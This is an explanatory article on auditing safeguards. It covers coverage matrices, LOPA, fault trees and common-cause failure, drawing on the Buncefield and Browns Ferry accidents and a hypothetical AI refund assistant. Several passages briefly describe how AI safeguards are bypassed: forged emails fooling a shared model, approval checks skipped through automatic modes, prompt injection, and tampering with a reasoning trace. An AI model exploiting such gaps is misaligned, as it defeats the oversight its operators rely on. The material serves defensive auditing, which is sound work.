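# Auditing the safeguards of an AI system: coverage, gaps and dependence between barriers

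## What a safeguard coverage audit is

A safeguard coverage audit checks whether the protective measures around a system guard against the things that can go wrong with it. The auditor lists the ways the system could do harm, lists the measures meant to stop them, and compares the two lists. The auditor looks for routes to harm that no measure stops, and for measures that look separate but would fail together. Engineers in chemical plants, offshore oil and nuclear power developed most of the methods, and people who build or oversee AI systems have begun to borrow them.

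No AI safeguard is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical safeguards now in use and finds limits to each. For example, some attacks get past filters, and human reviewers tend to trust a system more than they should. The report's answer is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards against one harm so that the harm is prevented even if some of them fail. This is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes do not line up. A developer might combine a model trained for safety with input and output filters and a monitor. The number of layers alone does not show whether they protect against a particular failure.

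### Safeguards, pathways and boundaries

A safeguard is any measure that can stop a failure pathway or limit its harm. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* similarly defines it as something that either interrupts a chain of events or reduces the consequences. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues covers only prevention, defining a safeguard as a measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". An auditor needs to consider measures that limit harm as well, and to look beyond what a measure is intended to do. Many safety engineers say "barrier" instead of "safeguard", and here the two words mean the same. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a study written with the Norwegian offshore industry in mind, found no common definition of a safety barrier in the literature and several similar terms in use across industries.

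A failure pathway is a sequence of events that leads from an initiating cause to a harm. It usually includes a boundary that the failure must cross to do harm, such as the one between an agent's workspace and the internet. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, for instance by running commands or sending messages.) There are fewer boundaries than pathways, so an auditor who cannot imagine every failure can still check which safeguards, if any, are in place at each boundary.

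Sklet ties each barrier to a specific hazard and a known function, and separates barriers from the factors that affect how well they work. For example, a third party's check of a repair is a barrier, while the checker's competence is a factor that affects how well the check works. By the same test, a filter on an AI system is a safeguard, but the training course for the people who tune it is not, because it only affects how well the filter works.

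Sklet also draws nine barriers along one accident sequence, in which corrosion or a badly assembled pipe joint causes a leak, the leak catches fire and people die. Five of the nine are preventive barriers, which act before the leak. Only two of these, condition monitoring and inspection, are used to look for corrosion. The other three (the worker's own check, the third party's check and a leak test) are used to look for faults in the assembly. Counting all five therefore overstates the number of barriers against either cause.

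The remaining four barriers limit the effects of the leak once it has begun: shutting down the process, cutting off ignition sources, dousing the fire and providing escape routes. Whether a safeguard prevents harm or limits it depends on which event is treated as the harm, since an escape route limits the effects of a fire but prevents a death. An audit therefore has to name the harm first. AI safeguards are mostly preventive. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, codes 452 safeguards, of which 247 are preventive, 141 detect something suspicious and only 48 contain the damage after the others have failed.

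### An office assistant with three safeguards

Suppose a small shop uses an AI assistant to read customers' email. The assistant can issue refunds, and it sends the customer a short notice with each one. The shop has three safeguards. A filter removes suspicious email before the assistant reads it. A manager must approve any refund above $200. The payment system pays out at most $1,000 in refunds a day.

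A checklist for this system has three lines, and all three get a tick.

Here are three ways the assistant could go wrong. A swindler might trick it with a batch of forged emails, each claiming an $800 refund for goods that nobody returned. It might misread a genuine email and refund $900 on a $90 order. Or it might copy one customer's address and purchases into another customer's refund notice.

A coverage matrix is a table with failure pathways as rows and safeguards as columns, whose cells say whether, and on what evidence, the safeguard stops the pathway. Leaving the evidence aside for a moment, the shop's matrix looks like this:

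| Failure pathway | Email filter | Manager's approval above $200 | Daily cap of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged emails claim $800 refunds | Prevents | Prevents | Limits |
| Assistant refunds $900 on a $90 order | | Prevents | |
| One customer's details go to another customer | | | |

The first row has three safeguards. The filter or the manager may stop the fraud outright, and if both fail, the cap allows one $800 refund and blocks the next. The second row relies on the manager alone. The email is genuine, so the filter should let it through, and $900 is under the cap. If the manager is in a hurry that day and misses the problem, the $900 is lost.

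The third row is empty, so that pathway is a gap, meaning that no working safeguard stops it. All three safeguards are at the boundaries where email comes in and money goes out. Private details leave through a different boundary, outgoing email, where the shop has no safeguard. The checklist could not have shown this gap because it listed only what the shop had already bought.

Software developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. Most had controls, but in 123 the researchers saw a way for an action that the software checks in interactive use to go ahead through another mode, such as an automatic one. Of those 123, 114 had approval or authorisation controls. Ticking "approval" would be correct for all 114, but it wouldn't show whether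 the control also covers the second route. Dai and colleagues present these as situations that need review and do not claim to have confirmed any vulnerability, so their count does not measure how often controls fail to cover the second route.

Matrices find gaps in practice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has a grid of seven agent layers against four classes of timing, and 7 of its 28 cells have no defence that anyone claims works there. Three of those seven cells contain documented attacks, so an auditor would start there.

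A matrix cannot reveal a threat that nobody listed. This matters because other work tends to start from the matrix. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), for example, uses a matrix of nine threats against six countermeasures to set the minimum scope of a quarterly exercise in which testers play the attacker, and to identify the risks that the organisation accepts in writing. A threat missing from the matrix is therefore missing from both the tests and the signed acceptance.

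### What a cell may record

The word "prevents" overstates what the shop knows. A filled cell can have any of three kinds of support, and people often mark all three with the same tick.

The shop's filter is designed to stop forged email, but nobody at the shop has tested it with a forgery. The cap is shown to work, because someone tried to pay out more than $1,000 in a test account and the system refused. The manager's approval needs a different entry in each row. Suppose the shop once planted ten mistaken refunds among the real ones and the manager caught nine. In the second row, approval is then shown to stop most mistakes. Nobody has run the same test with forged claims, where the order, the amount and the story all match, so in the first row the shop only assumes that the manager would notice. A checklist has only one entry for each safeguard, so it can't record this difference.

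The three kinds of support fail in different ways. A safeguard with a sound design can still be installed incorrectly. A test result holds for the cases tried under the test conditions, and can go out of date when the system changes. An assumption may be reasonable, but it leaves nothing to re-examine when circumstances change, and often nobody has recorded it.

Much of the published material on AI safeguards supports only the weaker entries. *Agents of Chaos* contains 660 links between attacks and safeguards, but these indicate only that a safeguard is relevant to an attack, not how effective it is. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a mechanism was present in a project's files but did not test it. They found ordinary software tests in 137 of their 157 projects. Only 8 had tests for prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in material the agent will read, in order to redirect it)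 or similar attacks. For a pathway that begins with hostile text, most of these projects could support no entry stronger than "designed to stop".

Even a carefully assigned mark can mislead if it doesn't show how much of the row the defence covers. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares twelve defences against seven categories of threat to agents that connect to outside tools. Two defences have a mark in every category, but their overall coverage is 30% by the framework's figures, and no defence in the table exceeds 34%.

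A cell sometimes needs two ratings. The matrix in *The AAM/5C Model* includes an audit of the agent's reasoning trace, the record of steps it took towards a decision. The trace provides strong evidence for detecting honest errors but is worthless against an attacker who controls the component that writes it. The cell therefore carries both ratings and is shaded for the lower one. Splitting the row into two pathways, error and attack, would show the same information, arguably more clearly.

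### The multiplication rule

Two safeguards in the first row of the shop's matrix can prevent the fraud, and it is tempting to multiply. The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of dangerous cases that it fails to stop. Say that the filter misses 1 forged email in 10 and that the manager, too, would approve 1 forged claim in 10. Of 100 forged emails the filter lets 10 through, the manager approves 1 of those 10, and the joint miss rate (the share that every safeguard in the stack fails to stop) is 1 in 100:

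$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

This holds only if the two fail independently, meaning that the chance of one failing is the same whether or not the other has failed. The rule that always holds is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{manager misses} \mid \text{filter missed}),$$

where the bar reads "given that". The last factor is the manager's miss rate on the emails that got past the filter, and those are not a fair sample of forgeries. They are likely to be the convincing ones. If the manager approves 5 of the 10, the joint miss rate is 5 in 100. If the manager approves all 10, it is 10 in 100, and against forged email the approval step has added nothing.

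Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal which of these is true. In all three cases, a manager who saw all 100 forgeries might approve 10 of them. The cases differ in how many of those 10 are among the 10 that the filter missed. To find out, someone has to run both safeguards on the same forgeries and count how many get past both.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently matters more as the stack grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with a stack of techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If ten such techniques fail independently, the chance that all fail at once is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance of a shared cause that defeats all ten, the stack is no better than the single technique, and adding an eleventh with the same weakness would not help. Reactor engineers have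 methods for calculating the cases between full independence and complete shared failure.

### Why safeguards fail together

A dependency is any reason why the failure of one safeguard makes the failure of another more likely. Four kinds cover most of what an auditor will meet:

- A shared component. Two smoke alarms run off the same fuse, and when the fuse blows neither of them sounds.
- One safeguard that needs another to work. A night guard goes to the door when the burglar alarm rings. If the alarm is dead the guard stays put, however alert.
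- A shared blind spot. Two proofreaders learned the same wrong spelling at school, and both let it pass. Nothing has broken here, so an inspection of either proofreader would find them working normally.
- One event that disables several. A flood in the basement ruins the fire pump and the emergency generator next to it.

The last kind came close to causing a nuclear explosion. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms intended for this kind of accident, but the accident defeated three of them. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so a single switch prevented the explosion.

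Engineers classify such failures in various ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term common-cause failure for multiple component failures with shared root causes. The older *Study of common cause failures. Phase I* uses six classes and separates cascades, in which one failure causes the next, from independent failures.

A plain coverage matrix shows none of the four. Suppose the shop's filter and its assistant use the same language model, and the manager reads only the assistant's summary of the customer's email. A forgery that fools the model will pass the filter, and the assistant will then summarise it to the manager as an honest complaint. The row still has "Prevents" entries in two columns, but both depend on the same model's judgement.

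An audit therefore needs, beside the matrix, a record of what each safeguard depends on: power, software, data, people, or another safeguard. This can be a diagram or a list. For the shop, the language model would appear under both the filter and the manager's approval, a sign that the two could fail together. Such a record is useful for finding shared components but not shared blind spots, since two products from different makers may have no listed component in common and still miss the same forgeries. Finding shared blind spots requires testing the safeguards on the same cases.

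Software makes even the list hard to draw up. *RIL-1101*, a guide to hazard analysis for digital control systems, points out that a reviewer of older analogue equipment could see its interconnections as wires and pipes. Interconnections in digital systems are less obvious, and unrecognised ones reduce the safety that redundant parts were meant to provide. AIChE has a stricter term, safety layer, for protection that the failure of another layer cannot compromise. The shop has three safeguards, but its filter and its manager do not count as two safety layers against forged email.

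## Independent layers of protection on fuel storage tanks

Chemical engineers developed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to estimate how often a particular accident would happen. In the calculation, they give credit only to safeguards that do not depend on one another, which are called independent protection layers. LOPA became common at British fuel depots after December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire and the vapour exploded.

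### From a first fault to a yearly frequency

A LOPA follows one scenario from a single cause to a single consequence. Take a tank that overflows because its level gauge sticks during a delivery. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Choose the scenario. The consequence here is an overflow, and the initiating event (the fault that starts it all) is the stuck gauge.
2. Estimate how often the initiating event happens, say 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
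3. List the candidate layers. This tank has an alarm, which tells an operator to stop the delivery, and an automatic shut-off.
4. Strike out any candidate that is not independent, effective and auditable.
5. Give each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. Say 0.1 for the alarm and its operator, and 0.01 for the shut-off.
6. Multiply, and compare the result with the frequency that the company is prepared to tolerate.

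If both layers pass the tests, the sum is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ overflows a year,}$$

or one in 10,000 years. A company whose limit is 0.0001 would leave the tank as it is.

Now suppose that the alarm reads the same gauge. A stuck gauge goes on showing a safe level however full the tank gets, so the alarm cannot sound. In this scenario its probability of failure is 1, and the sum becomes

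$$0.1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ overflows a year.}$$

That is ten times worse, and the company has to find another layer or a better shut-off.

An analyst can still credit the same alarm in other scenarios. If an operator sends petrol to the wrong tank, the gauge on that tank is working, so the alarm can sound. The analyst therefore has to decide on credit separately for each scenario, as with each cell of a coverage matrix.

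The figures in the example are close to the best that a company may claim. Under BS EN 61511, the standard for safety instruments in the process industries, the company must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. For an alarm that runs through such a system, it can claim at most a tenfold reduction in frequency. To claim a failure probability of 0.01 for the shut-off, it needs equipment that meets the standard.

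The tolerable frequency depends on how many people could die. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance for British depots after Buncefield, sets the limits. A scenario that could kill one person is broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 a year. For 11 to 50 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10 million. Above these levels, up to 1 in 10,000 a year, the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since the limits are for deaths, the analyst also multiplies the overflow frequency by the chances of calm weather, of ignition, of someone being nearby and of that person dying.

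### Three tests for a layer

An effective layer must detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A level sensor with a siren is only part of a layer, because somebody has to hear the siren and use a valve or pump to stop the flow. A layer's effectiveness also depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The wall around a tank, called a bund, can keep spilt petrol out of the ground water, but it cannot stop a vapour cloud from forming, so it does not count as a layer of protection against an explosion.

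To count as independent, a layer must not share a part with another layer or with the initiating event. Under the strictest reading, any shared sensor, valve or operator disqualifies it.

A layer is auditable if the company can show that it still works. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks how the layer's performance could get worse, what to check and how often. Checking equipment usually means testing it realistically, while checking people may mean watching them carry out the task in an exercise.

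### The overflow at Buncefield

Tank 912 at Buncefield had more equipment than the tank in the example. The regulators' account of the accident is *Buncefield* (2011), by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority. A delivery of petrol began at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Three alarms should have warned the supervisor at successively higher levels, but none sounded because all three took their reading from the stuck gauge.

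A high-level switch above the alarms, with its own sensor, should have closed the valves automatically, but it did not work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across in the still air. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

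The switch failed because its padlock was missing. The padlock was meant to hold the switch's test lever in the working position after testing. The installers thought it was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the lever could stay, or fall, in a position that disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained the padlock's purpose to the installers or the depot.

An analyst doing a LOPA of the stuck-gauge scenario would have rejected all three alarms. The analyst would also have rejected the red emergency stop button on the supervisors' screen after checking the wiring, because nobody had ever connected it. The switch would have been harder to reject because it had its own sensor and staff tested it periodically, so an analyst working from drawings and test records could easily have given it credit. But the test could leave the switch disabled, with a probability of failure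 of 1. Someone could discover this only by looking at the lever after a test and knowing where it should be. Audits of the depot established that systems were in place, but not whether they worked or whether anyone used them.

The assumed frequency of the initiating event would have been wrong too. The gauge had stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, a rate of about 50 times a year, which is 500 times the usual assumption of 0.1 a year. Supervisors noticed some of these faults and freed the gauge, so not every one put the tank in danger. But they did not log all of them, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

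The investigators did not blame any component shared by the gauge and the switch, but the same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Its staff did not understand the switch's padlock and never established why the gauge kept sticking. The depot's managers also failed to consider the two devices together. As the gauge became less reliable, the depot depended more on a switch that was often out of action.

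The official investigators recommended that such depots have an automatic system to prevent overfilling. According to the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2008), they said the system should be high-integrity and "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge. Tank 912 already had a separate switch, so separation alone would not have prevented the overflow.

### Errors in the industry's own studies

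Depot operators then sent LOPA studies of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, whose laboratory checked a sample. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) report the results in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. They collected data from 15 studies and reviewed seven in detail, labelling them Company A to Company G. They took the documents at face value and had no other knowledge of the sites.

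The most common fault was using figures from the tables in BS EN 61511 without evidence that they suited the site. Many studies also failed to show that their layers were independent. The same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer.

Company G made the mistake in the worked example. It counted failure of the gauging system as an initiating event, then credited that system's alarm as a protection with a 0.3 probability of failure, although the alarm would fail with the system. It also multiplied its accident estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, making the accident look ten times rarer. Chambers and colleagues suggested removing both factors, and training is also not a barrier by Sklet's test.

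Company B described its two alarm layers as independent. Each had its own sensor, but both appeared to run through the same programmable controller. The company gave the layers failure probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.02. The reviewers said that neither probability could be below 0.1, and that if the gauging system failed, the calculation should not credit either layer unless it included the shared failure. They also thought the company's figures for ignition and death were too low. Using more realistic values throughout, they estimated the accident's frequency at 0.008 a year, about 21 times the company's figure.

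Two layers of protection can also depend on the same person. At Company E, one operator seemed to respond to both the ordinary alarm and the independent one, and the reviewers would have credited only one of the two.

Some double counting took place before the analysts had listed any layers. Company D wanted to know how often a ship would bring more petrol than its papers showed and so overfill a given tank. It began with four shiploads a year and multiplied by the chances that the papers were wrong (0.01), that an outside inspector missed it (0.001), that the operator watching the transfer missed it (0.75) and that a second operator beside the tank missed it (0.001). A last factor of 1/9 picked out the tank:

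$$4 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.75 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.000000003 \text{ a year}$$

This is one event in 300 million years. Both operators and the alarm that the company later credited as a protection layer appeared to rely on the same gauging system. The operators' checks acted as safeguards, but the company had included them in the initiating event, so they never had to pass the test of independence.

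Placing checks in this way also makes studies hard to compare. The total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.0002 a year at Company A to almost 12 a year at Company B, a factor of about 50,000. Company B took 192 deliveries a year, against Company A's 14 deliveries of ethanol, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Company A's figures already allowed for several checks by staff and inspectors, while most of Company B's were for the original human errors.

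These faults did not always lead to a bad decision. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems. The faults are more dangerous when a study concludes that nothing more is needed, as three did. Only one of the 15 tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

The Process Safety Leadership Group took the review into account in its guidance of December 2009, and the regulators asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, report that the evidence in these studies had improved, but some analysts still counted a gauge's alarm as protection in the scenario where the gauge fails. In one study, a second operator checked the first one's reading of the level. The analysts gave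 each operator a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get a 1 in a million chance that both would err. People who work together tend to make related mistakes, and according to the guidance a second check may add little or nothing. Chambers and Pearson do not say how many studies had each fault, so it is unclear how much the guidance helped.

### Partly dependent layers

The strict rule exposes shared parts well because an analyst has to describe each layer from the sensor to the valve, so a controller or operator that serves two layers appears twice. Chambers and colleagues found several such cases at sites they knew only from the documents. Shared weaknesses in maintenance, like those at Buncefield, are less likely to show up in a description of the equipment.

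The rule's weakness is that it throws away layers that are only partly dependent. Suppose that a tank has two alarms with separate sensors, and that one operator answers both. The equipment of each alarm fails 1 time in 10, and so does the operator. An alarm works only if its equipment and the operator both do, so alone it fails with probability

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19.$$

Five of the 15 studies used this figure for each of two layers and multiplied, which gives 0.036. That is too low if the operator is the same person. Under the strict rule the second alarm gets no credit, and the answer stays at 0.19. That is too high, because the second alarm does help when the first one's equipment breaks. If an operator who misses one alarm also misses the other, the protection fails when the operator fails, or when the operator is ready but both sets of equipment are broken:

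$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.109$$

The strict answer errs on the safe side, but it could mislead a company about what to do next. The second alarm cuts the chance of failure by over 40%, yet the strict answer makes it look worthless. The fuller calculation also shows that the operator accounts for 0.1 of the remaining 0.109, so a third alarm for the same person would achieve almost nothing. The money would be better spent on an automatic shut-off.

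A less strict version of LOPA requires only "sufficient" independence between layers. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows an analyst to credit one layer that shares parts with the failed control system, up to a factor of ten. For example, if the gauge has failed, the analyst may still count the usual operator as the person who answers a separate alarm, but may have to remove that credit if the scenario began because the operator forgot to stop the delivery. The analyst has to justify such choices with a detailed study of how each part can fail, which removes much of LOPA's simplicity. Reactor engineers often use a beta factor instead, which estimates the share of failures that affect several components together.

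### One scenario at a time

Chambers and Pearson compare a LOPA study to a group of paths through a bowtie diagram, which shows the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other. Each path gets its own calculation, and the separate results can look reassuring even when the total risk is high. If each of a depot's 20 tanks is expected to overflow once in 10,000 years, an overflow is expected somewhere at the depot once in 500 years. Under the official guidance, a site with ten or more such tanks may need a separate assessment of the total risk.

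Adding up the risks from individual tanks does not help with an event that affects many tanks at once. The Buncefield fire engulfed more than 20 tanks, but the operators' risk assessments had never considered a fire in more than one. The site also lost power, which stopped the pumps that should have drained firefighting water from the bunds, and many of the bunds leaked. For accidents that could kill many people, the guidance recommends methods such as fault trees and event trees, which can combine a range of scenarios.

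Like a coverage matrix, a LOPA leaves out any scenario nobody has listed. None of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues examined explained its method for finding initiating events, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing.

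## Shared causes of failure in nuclear reactors

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 disabled several safety systems at once by burning the cables that served them. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around some cables. The fire spread into the cables and badly damaged the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room.

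Two reactors were running at the time, and the workers were building a third. NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin issued two days after the fire, lists the systems that normally remove heat after a shutdown among those lost. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it can melt. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) explains that the cable room was directly below the control room that the two reactors shared. The fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

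The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment, called trains or divisions, so that one could do the job if the other failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both trains were failing and that lights on the control panel gave false indications. The operators lowered the pressure in the Unit 1 reactor so that a condensate booster pump could serve as a makeshift water supply. This pump depended on relief valves to keep the pressure down. According to an NRC reconstruction of the fire, the valves failed closed, and the pump could not cool the core until someone repaired them. Normal shutdown cooling began at 9:10 the next morning.

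### Separation rules after the fire

The NRC appointed a group to draw lessons from the fire. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) remark in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that many things now seemed evident that had not been before. The plant's construction permit dated from 1966.

New fire rules, known as Appendix R, took effect in February 1981. They require one train of the equipment for hot shutdown, in which the reactor is off but still hot, to stay free of fire damage. The NRC lists three ways to protect it:

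- a barrier between the trains that can withstand fire for three hours;
- 20 feet between the trains, with fire detectors and automatic fire suppression;
- a one-hour barrier, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

NRC's *Appendix R to 10 CFR 50 Regarding Fire Protection* (1980), a letter to the owners of reactors licensed before 1979, also required these older plants to meet the separation rule, even if the agency's staff had already approved an alternative. The owners had to reassess every area where one fire could reach the cables of both trains. The reassessment covered cables with no safety function of their own, because a short circuit in one could make safety equipment operate wrongly.

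The rule protects only against the loss of safe shutdown. Its current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows a single fire to destroy redundant systems meant for other accidents if the plant can shut down safely without them. An auditor who read only "redundant trains are separated" could easily assume wider protection.

Separation also depends on the quality of the barrier. *40th anniversary of Browns Ferry fire signals US reactors*, an article by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, describes a scandal that began in 1992 over fire barriers widely used in the industry. Their tests were fraudulent, and the material turned out to be combustible. Any of these plants could have recorded the barrier in a coverage matrix as shown to work, and every plant that relied on the same tests would have made the same mistake.

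### A matrix of what each system needs

Appendix R deals with fire. To look for other shared causes of failure, reactor engineers draw up a dependency matrix, a table with safety systems as rows and the power, cooling and control systems they need as columns. An audit needs this record of dependencies alongside its coverage matrix.

In a simplified example, a reactor needs at least one of two pumps, A and B, to keep its core cool. Each pump has its own electrical board and controls, which count here as part of the pump. Both pumps' motors need cooling water from a single system, which runs on electricity from pump A's board.

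| System | Board A | Board B | Cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Needs | | Needs |
| Pump B | | Needs | Needs |
| Cooling water | Needs | | |

The last column shows that losing the cooling water would stop both pumps. Losing board A would also stop both, but this is harder to see because pump B has no entry in board A's column. The cooling water depends on board A, so if the board fails, pump A loses its power, the water stops and pump B overheats. The analyst therefore has to include the support systems as rows and follow each chain of dependencies to its end.

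Even a complete matrix of this kind could have missed the danger at Browns Ferry. The safety systems' cables happened to run through the cable room, but the systems did not need the room as they needed electricity. To catch this, the matrix needs columns for the locations of equipment and cables, as well as for the services they use.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree shows how the failures in the matrix combine. The analyst starts with the harm, here "neither pump runs", and works backwards through its causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. Each branch ends in basic events, such as a broken pump. If a component's failure contributes to several branches, it appears under each of them with the same name, because it is one event.

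Let $A$ and $B$ stand for breakdowns of the two pumps, $E_A$ and $E_B$ for failures of their boards, and $W$ for a breakdown of the water system. Write "or" as a plus sign and "and" as multiplication. Pump A stops if $A + E_A + W$ happens. Pump B stops if $B + E_B + W + E_A$ happens, where the last term is there because the water system needs board A. Both must stop, so the top of the tree is

$$(A + E_A + W) \times (B + E_B + W + E_A).$$

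Two rules simplify this. First, an event combined with itself is still the same event, so $W \times W = W$. Second, if $W$ alone is enough to cause the harm, then "$W$ and $B$" adds nothing new, and the analyst can drop it. What remains is

$$E_A + W + (A \times B) + (A \times E_B).$$

Each of these four terms is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together let the harm happen, all of which are needed. Two of these sets contain only one event. Although the plant has two pumps and two boards, losing either board A or the water system would stop all cooling.

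Suppose that each pump breaks down 1 time in 100 when the reactor needs it, and that each board and the water system fail 1 time in 1,000. When the probabilities are this small, the analyst can add up the cut sets:

$$0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00211.$$

Pump A stops about 0.012 of the time and pump B about 0.013. Multiplying these to estimate how often both stop ignores the shared parts and gives 0.000156, which is more than 13 times too low.

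The cut sets also show what to fix. The two single events make up about 95% of the total, so better pumps would barely reduce it. If the plant gives pump B its own cooling water, powered from board B, every cut set has two events and the total falls to about 0.000144.

A fault tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge of the plant. At Browns Ferry, a fault tree would have included "fire in the cable room" as a single-event cut set only if someone had traced the cables and thought of the fire. The largest term in the improved tree above, $A \times B$, also relies on the unstated assumption that the two pumps break down independently, although they may have the same maker and maintenance crew.

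### The beta factor

Analysts cannot draw every shared cause in a fault tree. A batch of bad grease could damage both pumps, or a fitter could make the same mistake on each. The beta factor, β, is an allowance for unmodelled causes like these. It is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable its twin.

Suppose that each of two identical trains fails with probability $p$. The analyst splits this into two parts. Shared causes disable both trains with probability $\beta p$. Each train also has causes of its own, which disable it with probability $(1-\beta)p$. There are then two ways to lose both trains. A shared cause can strike, or each train can fail from a cause of its own at the same time. Those separate causes are independent, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities:

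$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

The sum is approximate because it counts twice the rare case in which both things happen. For $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$,

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.00108.$$

If the two trains failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001. With shared causes included, it is nearly 11 times as high. Shared causes contribute over nine-tenths of this probability, even though they account for only a tenth of each train's failures.

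Replacing $A \times B$ with 0.00108 in the improved fault tree raises the total from 0.000144 to about 0.0011. With the shared water system, the same change raises the total from 0.00211 to about 0.0031. Separate cooling water still helps, but it now cuts the risk by a factor of less than three instead of nearly fifteen. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the two pumps failing together, so the plant should next find out what could cause this.

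The beta factor should not include causes that are already in the fault tree. If the analyst has drawn the shared water system as a basic event, including its failures in β would count them twice. Unlike β, a cut set also indicates what to repair. It therefore makes sense to model the known dependencies first and use β for the rest.

Analysts normally apply β to groups of similar components. The gauge and the high-level switch at Buncefield were different devices, so an analyst might not have put them in one group, although the same contractor looked after both.

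### Groups of three or more

Under the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component in the group. With a third identical train, the formula becomes $\beta p + ((1-\beta)p)^3$, or just over 0.001 for the same figures. The third train seems to reduce the risk by only about 7%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a fitter might make a mistake on two pumps and get the third right.

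The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. In a group of three, β is the chance that a component's failure has a cause it shares with at least one other, and γ (gamma) is the chance that such a cause disables the third as well. If γ is 0.5, a shared cause disables all three trains with probability

$$\beta \gamma p = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0005,$$

which is half the figure from the beta factor.

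The alpha factor model starts from events instead of components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define $\alpha_k$ as the chance that a failure event in a group of $m$ components disables exactly $k$ of them:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of recorded events in which $k$ components failed. Suppose that the records for pairs of pumps contain 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump and 5 disabled both. Then $\alpha_2$ is 0.05. Those events disabled 105 pumps in all, 10 of them together with their twin, so β is 10/105, or about 0.095. The two figures describe the same records, but an analyst who mistook one for the other would be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

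### Where the reactor figures come from

The American figures come from decades of operating records. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the event reports that reactor owners file, along with two collections of equipment failure reports, and enter the failures with a shared cause into a database for the NRC. They then adjust a general estimate using the recorded failures for a particular kind of equipment.

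For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an $\alpha_2$ of 0.0107, or about 1 failure event in 93. For a pair of pumps, this gives a β of about 0.02, so the 0.1 in the example is a conservative estimate. Even with a β of 0.02, two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together about three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The figures depend heavily on the type of equipment. Before adjustment for particular records, the average estimates for pumps and generators are about 40% to 70% below the general ones. The estimates for valves are about 20% to 100% above the general ones, and those for strainers, which keep debris out of the water, are about two to three times higher than the general ones. An analyst who used the general figure for strainers would badly underestimate the risk that several clog together.

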